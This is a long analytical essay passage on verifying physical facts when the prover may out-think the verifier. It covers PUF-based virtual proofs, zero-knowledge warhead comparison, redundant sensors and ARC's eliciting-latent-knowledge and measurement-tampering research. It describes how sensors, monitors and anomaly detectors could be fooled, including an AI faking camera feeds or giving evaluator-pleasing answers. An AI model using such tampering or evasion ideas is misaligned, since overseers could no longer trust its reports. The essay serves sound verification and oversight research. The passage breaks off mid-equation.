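Rowhammer and the two attacks with light come closest to what a superior physicist might do, because they used known laws in ways the designers had overlooked. Most of the other attacks needed patience, cheap equipment or a careful reading of how the device worked. A verifier could have prevented several of them with ordinary care, so these attacks are better evidence of poor design than of the limits of measurement. But they also show that a prover can often cheat without knowing more physics than the verifier.

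### When repairs help

Defenders reply that published attacks lead to repairs, so a list of old attacks makes current devices look worse than they are. They are partly right. Quantum cryptographers found a way to avoid having to trust detectors, and the attack on HAWK appeared before anyone relied on the scheme. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues recommend that safeguards agencies have people attack the agencies' own equipment to find its weaknesses and possible remedies.

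Other repairs have not lasted. The Leuven and Birmingham team published an earlier memory attack in 2024, and Intel and AMD issued fixes. The team bypassed those fixes the following year with Battering RAM. A flaw in a chip's permanent circuitry may remain for as long as the chip is in use, and the verifier may need the prover's permission to replace the chip.

When a prover keeps its attacks secret, nobody has a reason to repair the flaws unless other people find them too. Separate teams developed WireTap and Battering RAM at about the same time, much as OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography. But the teams in each pair had similar knowledge and tools. If a prover is far ahead, others could take much longer to catch up. Even friendly researchers may not publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld their methods, and the National Security Agency reportedly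 asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

Rediscovery also has to be nearly complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prover knows ten independent flaws in a meter, and that public researchers have a 20 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw in any given year. The probability that they find all ten within five years is

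(1 − 0.8⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

In the other 98 percent of cases, the prover still has at least one secret attack, and one is enough. Repairs also come too late for readings the verifier has already accepted.

The repairs that help most against a secretive prover remove the need to trust a component. Varying the sensitivity of Bob's detectors blocked one attack until someone modified the attack. Letting Eve own the detectors defeated every attack on them, because the security proof no longer depended on how they worked. The verifier still has to trust the power meter on the sealed room, because its reading is the only evidence that the rack is off.

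## Proving a physical fact without a trusted sensor

Researchers have proposed two ways for a verifier to check a physical fact without relying on a meter in the prover's building. In a virtual proof, the verifier gives the prover an object that behaves differently in different surroundings, then asks the prover to report its behaviour. In a physical zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns whether two objects match and nothing else about them. Both methods avoid ordinary sensors, which people have often fooled, but each relies on an assumption about what the prover can do with matter.

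### A chip that shows its own temperature

*Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) introduced virtual proofs, in which a prover and a verifier in different places exchange only digital messages. The prover's site holds no secret key and no hardware that the verifier trusts. Instead, the verifier prepares a witness object, privately records some of its behaviour, and gives it to the prover.

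To prove a temperature, the witness object is a circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. It takes a string of bits, the challenge, and returns a response. Tiny manufacturing differences make two chips with the same design respond differently, so engineers use PUFs to identify chips. They normally try to keep the responses the same at every temperature. Rührmair and colleagues chose a circuit whose responses change as it warms up, and used it as follows:

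1. The verifier holds the chip at each of several temperatures, applies random challenges, and keeps the responses in a secret list.
2. The verifier gives the chip to the prover.
3. Later, the prover claims that the chip is at, say, 35 °C.
4. The verifier sends challenges picked at random from the 35 °C part of the list.
5. The prover applies them to the chip and returns the responses.
6. The verifier accepts if enough responses match the list, and deletes the entries it has used so that the prover cannot replay them.

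The prototype combined four circuits on a Xilinx Spartan 6, a programmable chip. Each circuit was a ring of 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determined which of two nearly identical logic gates joined the ring. The ring settled into one of two stable patterns, depending on small differences in strength between the chosen gates. The combined response was 1 if an odd number of the four rings gave a 1.

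The researchers applied a million challenges at 27 to 75 °C, in steps of 4 °C, and took the majority of 11 readings each time to reduce noise. For the proof to work, responses had to vary less between repeated measurements at one temperature than between any two temperatures. At any one temperature, at most 1.4 percent of the challenges gave a response that changed during seven repeats, while 3.1 to 10.7 percent of the responses differed between two temperatures.

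The prototype therefore met the criterion, but only narrowly, so the verifier needs a long test. With 5,000 challenges, a chip at the wrong temperature would give at least 155 wrong responses on average, compared with about 70 at most for a chip at the right temperature. A year of daily tests that long would need a list of about 24 million entries. The team tested only one chip of this design.

### Distance and destruction

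The same paper describes a proof of distance that uses two translucent blocks of silicone filled with glass beads. A laser shining through both blocks produces a speckled pattern that depends on the position of the beads and the gap between the blocks. The verifier records patterns for various gaps and beam angles, hands the blocks to the prover, and later asks for the pattern at an angle it chooses.

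In tests with five pairs of blocks, ten beam settings and three distances, removing a block and putting it back changed the processed pattern by 8.7 percent on average, while changing the distance altered it by 36.3 percent. The measured resolution was 5.45 millimetres along the beam, the direction that matters for the gap, and 130 micrometres for a change in height. The paper's conclusion gives the resolution as 0.13 micrometres, apparently by mistake.

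To prove destruction, the researchers embedded a silicone block in a larger block of gelatin and beads. The prover shows that it has the whole object, dissolves the gelatin in water, and then shows that it has the inner block. The inner block's pattern differed from the original by about 36 percent with the gelatin in place, and by 10.9 percent on average after the gelatin was gone. The method proves destruction only for a specially made object. Rührmair and colleagues doubt that it could be done for arbitrary items, since a pile of ashes does not show what burned.

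### How a superior physicist would cheat

In the paper, the prover may open and inspect a witness object, "only being limited in his efforts by current technology". That limit is reasonable for an ordinary fraudster, but a prover who understands physics better than the verifier may have technology the verifier has never seen.

No law of physics forbids copying a block of beads. The quantum ban on copying applies to unknown quantum states, but the speckled pattern depends on where the beads are, which a good enough scanner could measure. The prover could then build a duplicate or calculate the pattern on a computer. It could also fake the proof of destruction by calculating the inner block's patterns without dissolving anything. The paper explicitly assumes that the prover can neither duplicate a block nor calculate its patterns.

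Simulating the temperature chip has already become easier. In 2015 Rührmair and colleagues believed that their combination of four rings was secure against any known attack at a fixed temperature. In *Going Deep*, Khalafalla, Elmohr and Gebotys (2020) trained neural networks to imitate the same type of circuit on the same family of chip. A network trained on 20,000 recorded challenge-response pairs correctly predicted 99.2 percent of new responses from the 64-stage version, and a million pairs raised that to 99.5 percent. Training the most efficient network took less than five minutes on one graphics card. An older machine-learning method did little better than guessing.

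Khalafalla and colleagues worked only at room temperature and excluded the roughly one-fifth of challenges for which a ring failed to settle. To fake every temperature in the 2015 experiment, a prover would need 13 such models, which would require roughly 260,000 measurements on a chip it already holds. The models' error rate is under one percent, below the genuine chip's 1.4 percent instability, so a verifier tolerant enough to accept the chip would probably accept the models too.

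The same team proposed scrambling the challenges before they reach the rings. This reduced the network's accuracy to 82 percent with 100,000 examples, but accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data. A defence that has withstood one group's attack in one paper gives little assurance against a prover with better methods.

The prover can also cheat with existing technology by keeping the chip at a different temperature from the room. Suppose the verifier uses the chip to check that the sealed room stays cool, as it should if the rack is off. The prover could run the rack and keep the chip beside it in a small refrigerated box. The chip's responses would be genuine and its temperature would be as claimed, but the verifier would wrongly conclude that the room was cool. Similarly, a timing check can correctly locate a box without locating the chips that belong beside it.

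Rührmair and colleagues also suggest "public" virtual proofs, in which the prover makes the object and publishes a simulation of it. The simulation must run more slowly than the object, so that a quick, correct answer shows the prover used the object. This is a poor choice when the prover understands physics better than the verifier, because the verifier has to know how fast the prover's best computer is.

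One of their proposals does rest on a law of nature. The verifier sends polarized photons, as in the quantum position checks, but the prover stores them until the verifier names one of two bases, chosen at random, for measuring each photon. The verifier then checks the results for the photons it had prepared in the basis it named. A prover that had measured early, in a basis halfway between the two, would be wrong on about 15 percent of those. It would pass a test of 100 photons about once in 2,000 attempts if the equipment were perfect. Better engineering would not improve the prover's odds, but the test proves only that the prover did not measure the photons before learning which basis to use. The researchers did not build this version, which needs a way to store photons.

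### Using the whole room as the witness object

If the witness object is the room itself, a prover cannot hide it in a refrigerated box. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea as a way to check that nobody has removed warheads from a store. On a single visit, the verifier installs two antennas and a set of motorized mirrors that reflect radio waves. The signal between the antennas depends on the mirrors' angles and everything else in the room. The verifier records the signal for a secret list of mirror settings, and the parties seal the room. From then on, the verifier sends these settings remotely, perhaps one a minute, and the prover must quickly return the matching signals.

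The researchers used 20 mirrors in a steel container six metres long, with empty drums in place of warheads. Moving a drum by about a millimetre changed the signal by more than its normal variation over four weeks. Moving it 7.5 millimetres changed the signal as much as removing it.

There are about 10¹⁸ usefully different mirror settings, far too many for the prover to record. Fully simulating the radio waves would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a thousand times as many as in the largest such simulations the team knew of. That gap is based on the supercomputers of 2023, and a prover might close it with faster machines or a better approximation.

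Machine learning is the more immediate danger. The team's best neural network could not fool the verifier after about a million examples, but the researchers estimate that 11 million would be enough. The prover could collect these in eight weeks of continuous measurement, well within the years that warheads spend in storage. With 16 mirrors instead of 20, three million examples would be enough. If the data needed keeps growing at the rate those two figures imply, using 40 mirrors would stretch the eight weeks to about eight years. That would be a useful margin, but software that needed a tenth as much data would cut it to less than a year.

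Tobisch and colleagues mention data centers as a possible use. The method could show that nobody had removed the rack from the sealed room. It would be less suited to showing that the rack was off, because chips can start computing without anything in the room changing position.

### Comparing warheads without measuring their secrets

A treaty might require a state to dismantle nuclear warheads. The state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones, so the verifier needs to check each item. But a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. The traditional solution is an information barrier, a box of electronics that takes the full measurement but displays only a green or red light. The state fears that the box will leak the design, and the verifier fears that someone has rigged it to show green.

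*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a compromise in which the verifier supplies the box. The prover runs the test, commits to the result without revealing it, and takes the box apart to look for tricks before releasing the result. The researchers prefer methods in which no instrument ever records the secret.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the unchecked pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals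 are equal, the bags held the same number, unless Alice made one pair unequal and Bob happened to leave that pair unchecked, which has a one in ten chance of happening.

In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used detectors with no electronics, which are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. Now and then a fast neutron turns a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so a detector adds up everything it has received until someone puts it under pressure to reset it. An inspection has the following steps:

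1. The parties agree on a total number of bubbles, N_max, that every detector should show at the end.
2. The prover privately measures its own warheads at various angles and neutron energies. If a detector behind a genuine warhead would gain N_ref bubbles, the prover exposes it to neutrons beforehand until it holds N_max − N_ref.
3. The verifier chooses an angle and an energy, and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which item. One of the items is a reference warhead that the verifier already accepts as genuine.
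4. The parties expose the items to the neutron beam and count the bubbles.

For a genuine item, every detector should show

(N_max − N_ref) + N_ref = N_max

A genuine warhead gives a flat result, as if there had been no warhead in the way. The inspector learns nothing from the random variation either, because its size depends only on N_max. Suppose N_max is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would add 500 bubbles to one detector, so the prover preloads 700. If somebody has removed material and 620 bubbles form instead, the total is 1,320. The excess of 120 is suspicious because the usual random variation is about √1,200, or 35.

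### The experiment and its detectors

Philippe and his team tried this at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They used neutrons with an energy of 14 million electron volts, a row of seven detectors and a single viewing angle. Ten exposures of about four minutes each gave an N_max of 1,191. They tested one item identical to the reference and four altered ones.

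| Item tested | Chance that a genuine item would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily caught three of the four fakes. The aluminium substitution was harder to detect, and a verifier who rejected only items below one percent would have accepted it. More bubbles or repeated tests would help. The experiment demonstrates the principle, but it used no plutonium or uranium, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would catch a carefully designed fake warhead.

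The two parties need to trust different things about the detectors. The prover makes them and preloads them in private, so it has to trust only that the verifier will do no more than count bubbles. The verifier chooses at random which detectors to use, may take others home to test, and can have some of the used ones reset and tested again. Each party also monitors the neutron beam with its own counter.

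These precautions work well against a few rigged detectors, but less well if all the detectors share a hidden property that matters only during the inspection. The energy a neutron needs to form a bubble depends on temperature, which the Princeton team kept steady to within about a third of a degree. A verifier who knows this can measure the temperature. But a prover who knows more chemistry might make a gel that responds to something the verifier would not think to measure, and the samples the verifier took home would behave normally.

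### What the mathematics covers

The prover could also preload a set of detectors to match a fake. It would then have to hope that the verifier put that set behind the fake. With n items in all, including the reference, the chance of this is at most 1/n. If the sets end up in the wrong places, the cheat might still pass by luck, with a probability of at most β. The chance of getting away with it is therefore no more than

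1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β = 0.1, the prover's chance of cheating successfully is 19 percent. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7 percent. The prover cannot guess a truly random choice, however much physics it knows, so the 1/n term is as secure as the verifier's source of randomness. The prover's knowledge could raise β, which depends on how closely a fake can imitate a warhead.

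*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) makes this division between mathematics and physics precise. It replaces every physical operation, such as sealing a bin or counting neutrons, with an idealized function and proves theorems about the resulting procedure. The theorems apply to the real procedure if the real operations behave like the idealized ones.

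Fisch and colleagues improved the marble method, which leaks a little information. If Alice has added a random number of marbles between 0 and 99 and the final total is 3, Bob knows that the bag held at most three. In the improved version, she prepares two pairs of bins for each random number r, one pair with r marbles in each bin and the other with r + 100. She works out the totals and uses whichever pair ends up between 100 and 199. Every total in that range is then equally likely for any number of marbles below 100 in each bag.

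The theorems cover only a list of permitted physical operations. Fisch and colleagues say in a footnote that anything outside the list should be either irrelevant or recognizably malicious, and that this is "not a formal mathematical notion, but a physical assumption". A party that understands physics better than the verifier would look for an operation that is missing from the list and that the verifier would not recognize as cheating. The proofs also consider only parties that want to avoid being caught, which is reasonable under a treaty unless a state is about to abandon it.

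### The reference warhead

Matching shows only that the items are alike. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), points out that every item could pass and still be equivalent to an empty container. The verifier needs at least one warhead that it has good reason to think is real, and has to keep track of that warhead between inspections.

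The usual suggestion for obtaining a genuine warhead is to take one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, after an unannounced visit. This is sensible because a state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences, but the argument rests on the prover's incentives rather than on nuclear physics. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges that a complete solution would need classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile, and leaves the question open.

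Marleau and colleagues also found that honest mistakes can reveal secrets. If the item is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the result. If the neutron beam fails to switch on, the detectors show only the preloaded pattern, from which the verifier can work out the whole image.

### Fakes that match under neutrons

The neutron comparison assumes that for any significantly different object, there is some angle and energy at which the difference shows. How many angles and energies the verifier needs depends on the fake. At 14 million electron volts, an inch of steel stops 44 percent of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium stops 27 percent. If μ is how strongly a material absorbs or scatters neutrons and x is its thickness, the fraction that gets through is

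e^(−μx)

The attenuation coefficient μ is about 0.58 per inch for steel and about 0.315 for aluminium. Ignoring neutrons that scatter into the detectors from elsewhere, 3.7 inches of aluminium would therefore look the same as a two-inch steel cube. A prover that knew the angle and energy in advance could have fooled the Princeton set-up with a longer piece of aluminium. Turning the item sideways would expose the substitution, as would changing the neutron energy, because the ratio between the two metals' coefficients depends on energy.

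Researchers have since moved to methods that respond to individual isotopes. Each heavy isotope absorbs neutrons or photons especially strongly at its own set of energies, called resonances, so a thicker piece of another material cannot reproduce the whole pattern. In the photon version, developed at MIT, the beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil of secret composition. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that nuclei in the foil absorb the remaining photons and emit new ones. The verifier sees only the combined effect of warhead and foil, and compares it with the result for the reference warhead and the same foil.

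This system makes substitutions much harder than a comparison at a single energy does, but a fake reference warhead would defeat it. R. Scott Kemp, one of its inventors, is quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* calling it the first "unspoofable" system of its kind, which is too strong.

In simulations of a later neutron version, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018) found that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) showed experimentally that a neutron beam can compare two objects' isotopes and shapes if the verifier rotates them. The verifier can still work out the combined mass of the object and the secret filter, which sets an upper limit on what the object contains. Adding one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium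 to the filter makes that limit too high to be useful.

These methods again rely on electronics, which bubble detectors had avoided. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) tries to make the electronics easier to check by using a circuit that passes only chosen resonances and outputs simple pulses. The verifier then has no digital hardware to authenticate. It must still trust the simpler circuit, but it has fewer places to search for a hidden switch.

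### Two assumptions about matter

Virtual proofs assume that the prover cannot copy or simulate certain objects. No known physical law prevents this for ordinary chips and blocks of beads, so the assumption depends on the limits of the prover's skill. That makes it a weak basis for checking a prover who understands physics better than the checker, and the neural networks of 2020 show how quickly it can fail. The photon test is an exception, but it proves very little about the prover's surroundings.

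Warhead comparison assumes that no substitute can match a real warhead at every angle and energy the verifier might choose. This is a much better assumption because it depends on how nuclei interact with neutrons. Physicists have measured those interactions in detail, and an unknown force is unlikely to help the prover. A prover who understands physics better than the verifier could still search for a shape and mixture of materials that comes close enough to pass. The verifier can make that search much harder by choosing the angle and energy only after the prover has built the item, because a fake would then have to match the warhead at every possible choice.

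Secrecy has a drawback here that grows with the prover's advantage. A flat pattern of bubbles contains no trace of the object that produced it, so verifiers who later learn of a new kind of fake cannot find out whether they have already accepted one. Seismologists who found a better way to recognize explosions could go back to their old recordings.

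## Many sensors, and scenes that are faked as a whole

A verifier who cannot fully trust any one instrument can install several. To make the sealed room look idle, the prover might then have to fool the clamp meter on the power cable, a thermometer in the cooling water, a microphone that picks up fan noise, a radio receiver tuned to electrical noise from the chips, and a camera. This makes ordinary cheating much harder, but it helps far less against a single trick that works on every sensor, and a prover who understands physics better than the verifier is more likely to have one.

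### The case for redundancy

Different sensors have different weaknesses. A second wire through the clamp cancels the magnetic field around the cable but does not change the water temperature. The verifier can also hide some sensors, so the prover does not know what it has to fool, or run surprise experiments, such as turning off the cooling for ten minutes to see how fast the room warms.

Conservation of energy connects the readings. Over any period,

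electricity in = heat out + increase in stored energy

If cooling water flows at half a litre a second, the rack's 10 kilowatts of heat warms it by about 4.8 °C. If a prover spoofs the power meter into reading zero but doesn't also fake the water readings, the two contradict each other, and the verifier can spot this without knowing how the spoofing worked. The check is weaker for a room that should be idle, because false readings that are all zero are consistent with each other. The prover can also use the equation to work out exactly what else it has to forge.

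In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, suggests installing many redundant sensors and having both people and AI systems look for ways to defeat them. The defenders only have to judge whether a particular set of readings could be the result of tampering, not build a sensor that always recognizes cheating. They can also be strict and treat any oddity that could have been avoided as a failure. The author finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace.

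### One cause that fools every sensor

Suppose the prover has a probability of 0.1 of fooling each of five sensors, and that success with one has no bearing on the others. Its chance of fooling all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now add a 1 percent chance that the prover knows of one effect that fools them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If q is the probability of a common cause, p is the probability of fooling each sensor separately and n is the number of sensors, the chance that all of them are wrong is

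q + (1 − q)pⁿ

| Number of sensors | No common cause | 1% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 |

With five sensors, the common cause accounts for almost all of the risk, so adding a sixth barely changes the total, while halving q would roughly halve it.

The verifier can reduce q by choosing sensors that have little in common, but it can only avoid the shared features it knows about. The five sensors in the sealed room measure different things, yet they might all use the same kind of chip to turn voltages into digits, take their time from the same clock and sign their readings with the same scheme. A prover that could forge those signatures would not need to tamper with any of the sensors. The OPERA physicists timed thousands of neutrinos, but every measurement depended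 on the same loose cable.

An effect unknown to the verifier raises q, because the verifier cannot choose sensors that are immune to it. Testing will not give a good estimate of q, because a thousand trials in which nobody cheats show only how often the sensors fail by accident. Repeating the measurement does not help much, since a prover that can use the effect today will probably still be able to use it tomorrow, and a year of daily readings could all be false.

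### A diamond in a vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a thought experiment in which the whole scene may be faked. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and an AI predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses these predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. The predicted pictures look the same whether a plan keeps the diamond in the vault or lets a thief take it and makes the cameras show a diamond anyway.

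The AI may know the difference, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond will really be there. Researchers call the problem of getting the AI to report what it knows eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The AI could learn to report what it expects to happen, or it could learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers as long as nobody tampers with the cameras, and the owner can reliably check the answers only in those cases. A verifier has the same problem if it relies on an AI to interpret its sensors, or if the prover is an AI that the verifier can question.

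Several people proposed solutions similar to the defences a verifier would naturally try, and an ARC researcher looked for a counterexample to each. One proposal was to hide some sensors from the AI and show their readings only to the person judging its answers. But the AI might notice the hidden sensors, or work out from the owner's past behaviour where they probably are. It could then predict every reading and give the answer that a person who had seen them all would believe.

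A commenter replied that the owner controls the AI's data, so an AI trained before the new sensors existed, on data that left out the owner's habits, should have no reason to allow for those sensors. The researcher answered that it is hard to remove knowledge of a whole type of sensor from an AI that otherwise understands the world. For example, an AI that knows a lot about human civilization will know that people can build microphones. A treaty verifier would have even less control, because a prover decides what to learn.

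Another proposal was to ask the AI what imaginary sensors would show, so that the owner could consult far more sensors than anyone could install. But the AI may know that a sensor does not exist, and nobody knows what it would then predict. The same commenter suggested training the AI on doctored recordings, such as sound from a real microphone paired with video taken when the microphone was absent. The researcher thought the AI might then learn to predict whatever process had produced the recordings.

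No sensor would help against some kinds of tampering. The researcher imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If the owner broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk.

The owner could instead ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose a fake, such as building an X-ray machine to look into the vault. This fails if the first AI has also tampered with whatever records the result. The experiment itself could also create convincing signs of a fake in a vault that nobody had touched. If that is possible for any vault, a suspicious result is not evidence of tampering.

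Allowing only short experiments may not solve this. Suppose an AI can use 10N + 100 steps to build a fake that takes N steps to expose. A fake that took 200 steps to build takes 10 to expose, so a short experiment would find it. One that took 3,100 steps to build takes 300 to expose. That is more than the 200 steps needed to tamper with a clean room, so the most thoroughly faked room would look the safest.

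The researcher claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. A verifier choosing instruments today has little reason to distrust a thermometer because of machines that can make an egg yolk on demand. But the counterexamples refute any claim that hidden sensors or surprise experiments must work against an opponent of unlimited ability.

### A theorem about honest answers

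Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They describe the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The AI's answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the AI considers most probable, given what it has observed. The evaluator cannot see Y directly, so the training reward is

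U = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess about Y, and 0 otherwise

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that always earns the highest possible reward will repeat those mistakes, which is dishonest whenever it knows the correct answer. A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Honest answers and the evaluator's guesses then earn the same reward during training, so a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may produce one that answers honestly or one that gives the evaluator's guesses.

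The paper's title overstates this result, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that honest AIs are unlikely. The result also covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. The theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That assumption is generous when the AI understands physics better, because its honest account of a sensor might depend on a concept the verifier lacks. Friedl and colleagues leave that harder case to future work and offer no solution to ELK.

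### Normal readings with abnormal causes

Researchers can get around a theorem about behaviour by looking inside the AI. In ARC's proposal, they first collect cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras. They then look for an explanation of how the AI's internal workings lead it to predict a picture of a diamond in those cases. When the AI predicts the same picture in a new case, they check whether that explanation still applies.

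Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame of video to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same because the replica is a good copy. ARC argues that even a replica accurate to the last atom would count as abnormal. A diamond usually stays as it is because small disturbances cannot rearrange its atoms, but in the theft a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind.

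Nobody knows whether different causes can always be told apart. ARC's example of how they might not be comes from number theory. If n is a prime number, then for every whole number a,

aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n

Checking this for a few values of a is a quick test for primes. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a, through a coincidence among its factors. A computer that had learned only this test could not distinguish primes from numbers that pass by such a coincidence. Mathematicians did not find better tests until the 1970s. ARC's article on distinguishing mechanisms gives a guess of about 20 percent for the chance of a general theorem strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering with sensors.

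David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more worried about false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a thief who sends tiny robots to steal the diamond and a guardian AI that shoots them down with its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason unlike any in the training cases. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. A treaty could not survive if new equipment, such as a cooling pump, always led to an accusation.

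He also discusses a proposal that looks for signs of a half-finished fake. Researchers would delete some of the AI's planned actions and ask what the cameras would then show. If the AI wasn't planning to fake the pictures, the diamond might be missing, but the cameras would agree with each other. If it was, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty vault.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems. Thirty actions have more than a billion possible subsets, although a good search might not need to try them all. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting the order to hire them would leave no half-finished fake. A guardian protecting the cameras from a thief would look guilty, because deleting half of its work would let the thief alter half of the cameras. ARC's earlier counterexamples suggest that an AI could also install a device that stops everything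 unless its next 50,000 actions follow a fixed plan. Any deletion would then prevent the tampering altogether.

Experiments have had mixed results. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, wrote thousands of short computer programs in which a "diamond" sits in a digital vault. Three measurements report how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a description of the vault. In a fake, the diamond might be replaced with an equally hard rock and the code behind the other two measurements rewritten. The task was to separate real diamonds from fakes when all three measurements looked right. The researchers' methods did better than simple baselines on most of their four datasets but were far from perfect, even though people had written the fakes by hand.

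*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that some detectors worked well on certain tasks but none worked for all the models and tasks tested. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method, which checks whether a new output depends on a model's learned parameters in the same way as outputs from trusted examples. In a more recent account of ARC's research, an ARC member writes that nobody has yet turned the original hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

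These methods also need access to the AI's internal workings and a set of cases known to be free of tampering. If the prover was already fooling the sensors when the verifier collected those cases, its fakes would count as normal.

### What a complete fake would cost

The tiny machines in ARC's counterexample work instantly, need no visible source of energy and appear without anyone seeing them built. A real prover would have to achieve all of this with physical equipment.

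A fake has to respond as quickly as the real thing. If the verifier sends a radio pulse at a rack three metres away, the echo returns in 20 nanoseconds, which leaves very little time to calculate a false one. A metal dummy of the right shape would reflect the pulse correctly without calculating anything. But it would also need the right weight, heat capacity and electrical behaviour, and each further property the verifier can test makes the dummy harder to build. A fake that passes 95 percent of the tests on the verifier's list would have an 8 percent chance of passing 50 tests chosen at random and a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100. These figures don't cover tests that the verifier has not thought of.

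The energy involved makes some fakes much easier than others. An ordinary electric heater can imitate the 10 kilowatts of heat from a working rack, but to make a working rack look idle, the prover has to put the same amount of heat somewhere, such as into a steady supply of ice.

The prover must also build the fake without being noticed. If the verifier's sensors are already running, the prover has to fool them during construction, when the scene is incomplete and hardest to keep consistent. A prover that has the building to itself before the first inspection can take its time. Early access may therefore help the verifier more than adding sensors later.

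However, the prover may not have to fake the room. ARC points out that if a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, anyone who controls the data centre can rewrite it. A hundred sensors that report to one computer are only as safe as that computer. ARC is also uneasy about a world where the most capable AI systems would tamper with sensors if they could and only the defenders' greater physical power stops them, because one mistaken assumption could undo that protection.

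### Was the first gravitational wave a fake?

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's two gravitational-wave detectors recorded what looked like two black holes merging more than a billion light-years away. The detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Louisiana and Washington State, and the signal reached them seven milliseconds apart, less than the ten milliseconds light would take to travel between them. It arrived four days before the upgraded detectors' first official run, and it was so clear that many on the team assumed it was a test.

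They had good reason to, because LIGO had a group of four people who secretly planted false signals to keep the others alert. In 2010 the team spent six months analysing a strong signal and concluded that it was a gravitational wave from the direction of Canis Major. They learned that it had been planted only just before they submitted their results, according to Nicola Twilley's article for The New Yorker, reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2018). Two detectors on opposite sides of the country had agreed because the same people had access to both. The planted signal had left evidence in LIGO's records, but the analysts were not allowed to look for it under the rules of the exercise.

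In 2015 the group denied planting anything. David Reitze, LIGO's director and one of the four, then began to worry that somebody had faked the signal maliciously. In *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (2015), the physicist Matthew Evans explained that a forger could have altered the stored data, added a signal inside the control computers, or attached extra hardware to the detectors.

The stored data were hard to alter because each observatory quickly sent them to three separate systems, which cross-checked the copies. A forger would have had to change the files at both observatories and at the California Institute of Technology, then erase the logs. The signal also appeared in more than 30 recorded channels at each detector, each time in a slightly different form. A convincing fake would have needed the right form in every channel, even though engineers had changed some of the settings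 only weeks earlier.

To look for a signal added inside the computers, Evans used the way LIGO controls its mirrors. Two light sensors, A and B, measure the difference between the lengths of the detector's arms. Computers filter these measurements and send corrections to devices that push on the mirrors. For each point n along the way, Evans calculated the signal that should have been there,

expected signal at n = (filter Aₙ applied to sensor A) + (filter Bₙ applied to sensor B)

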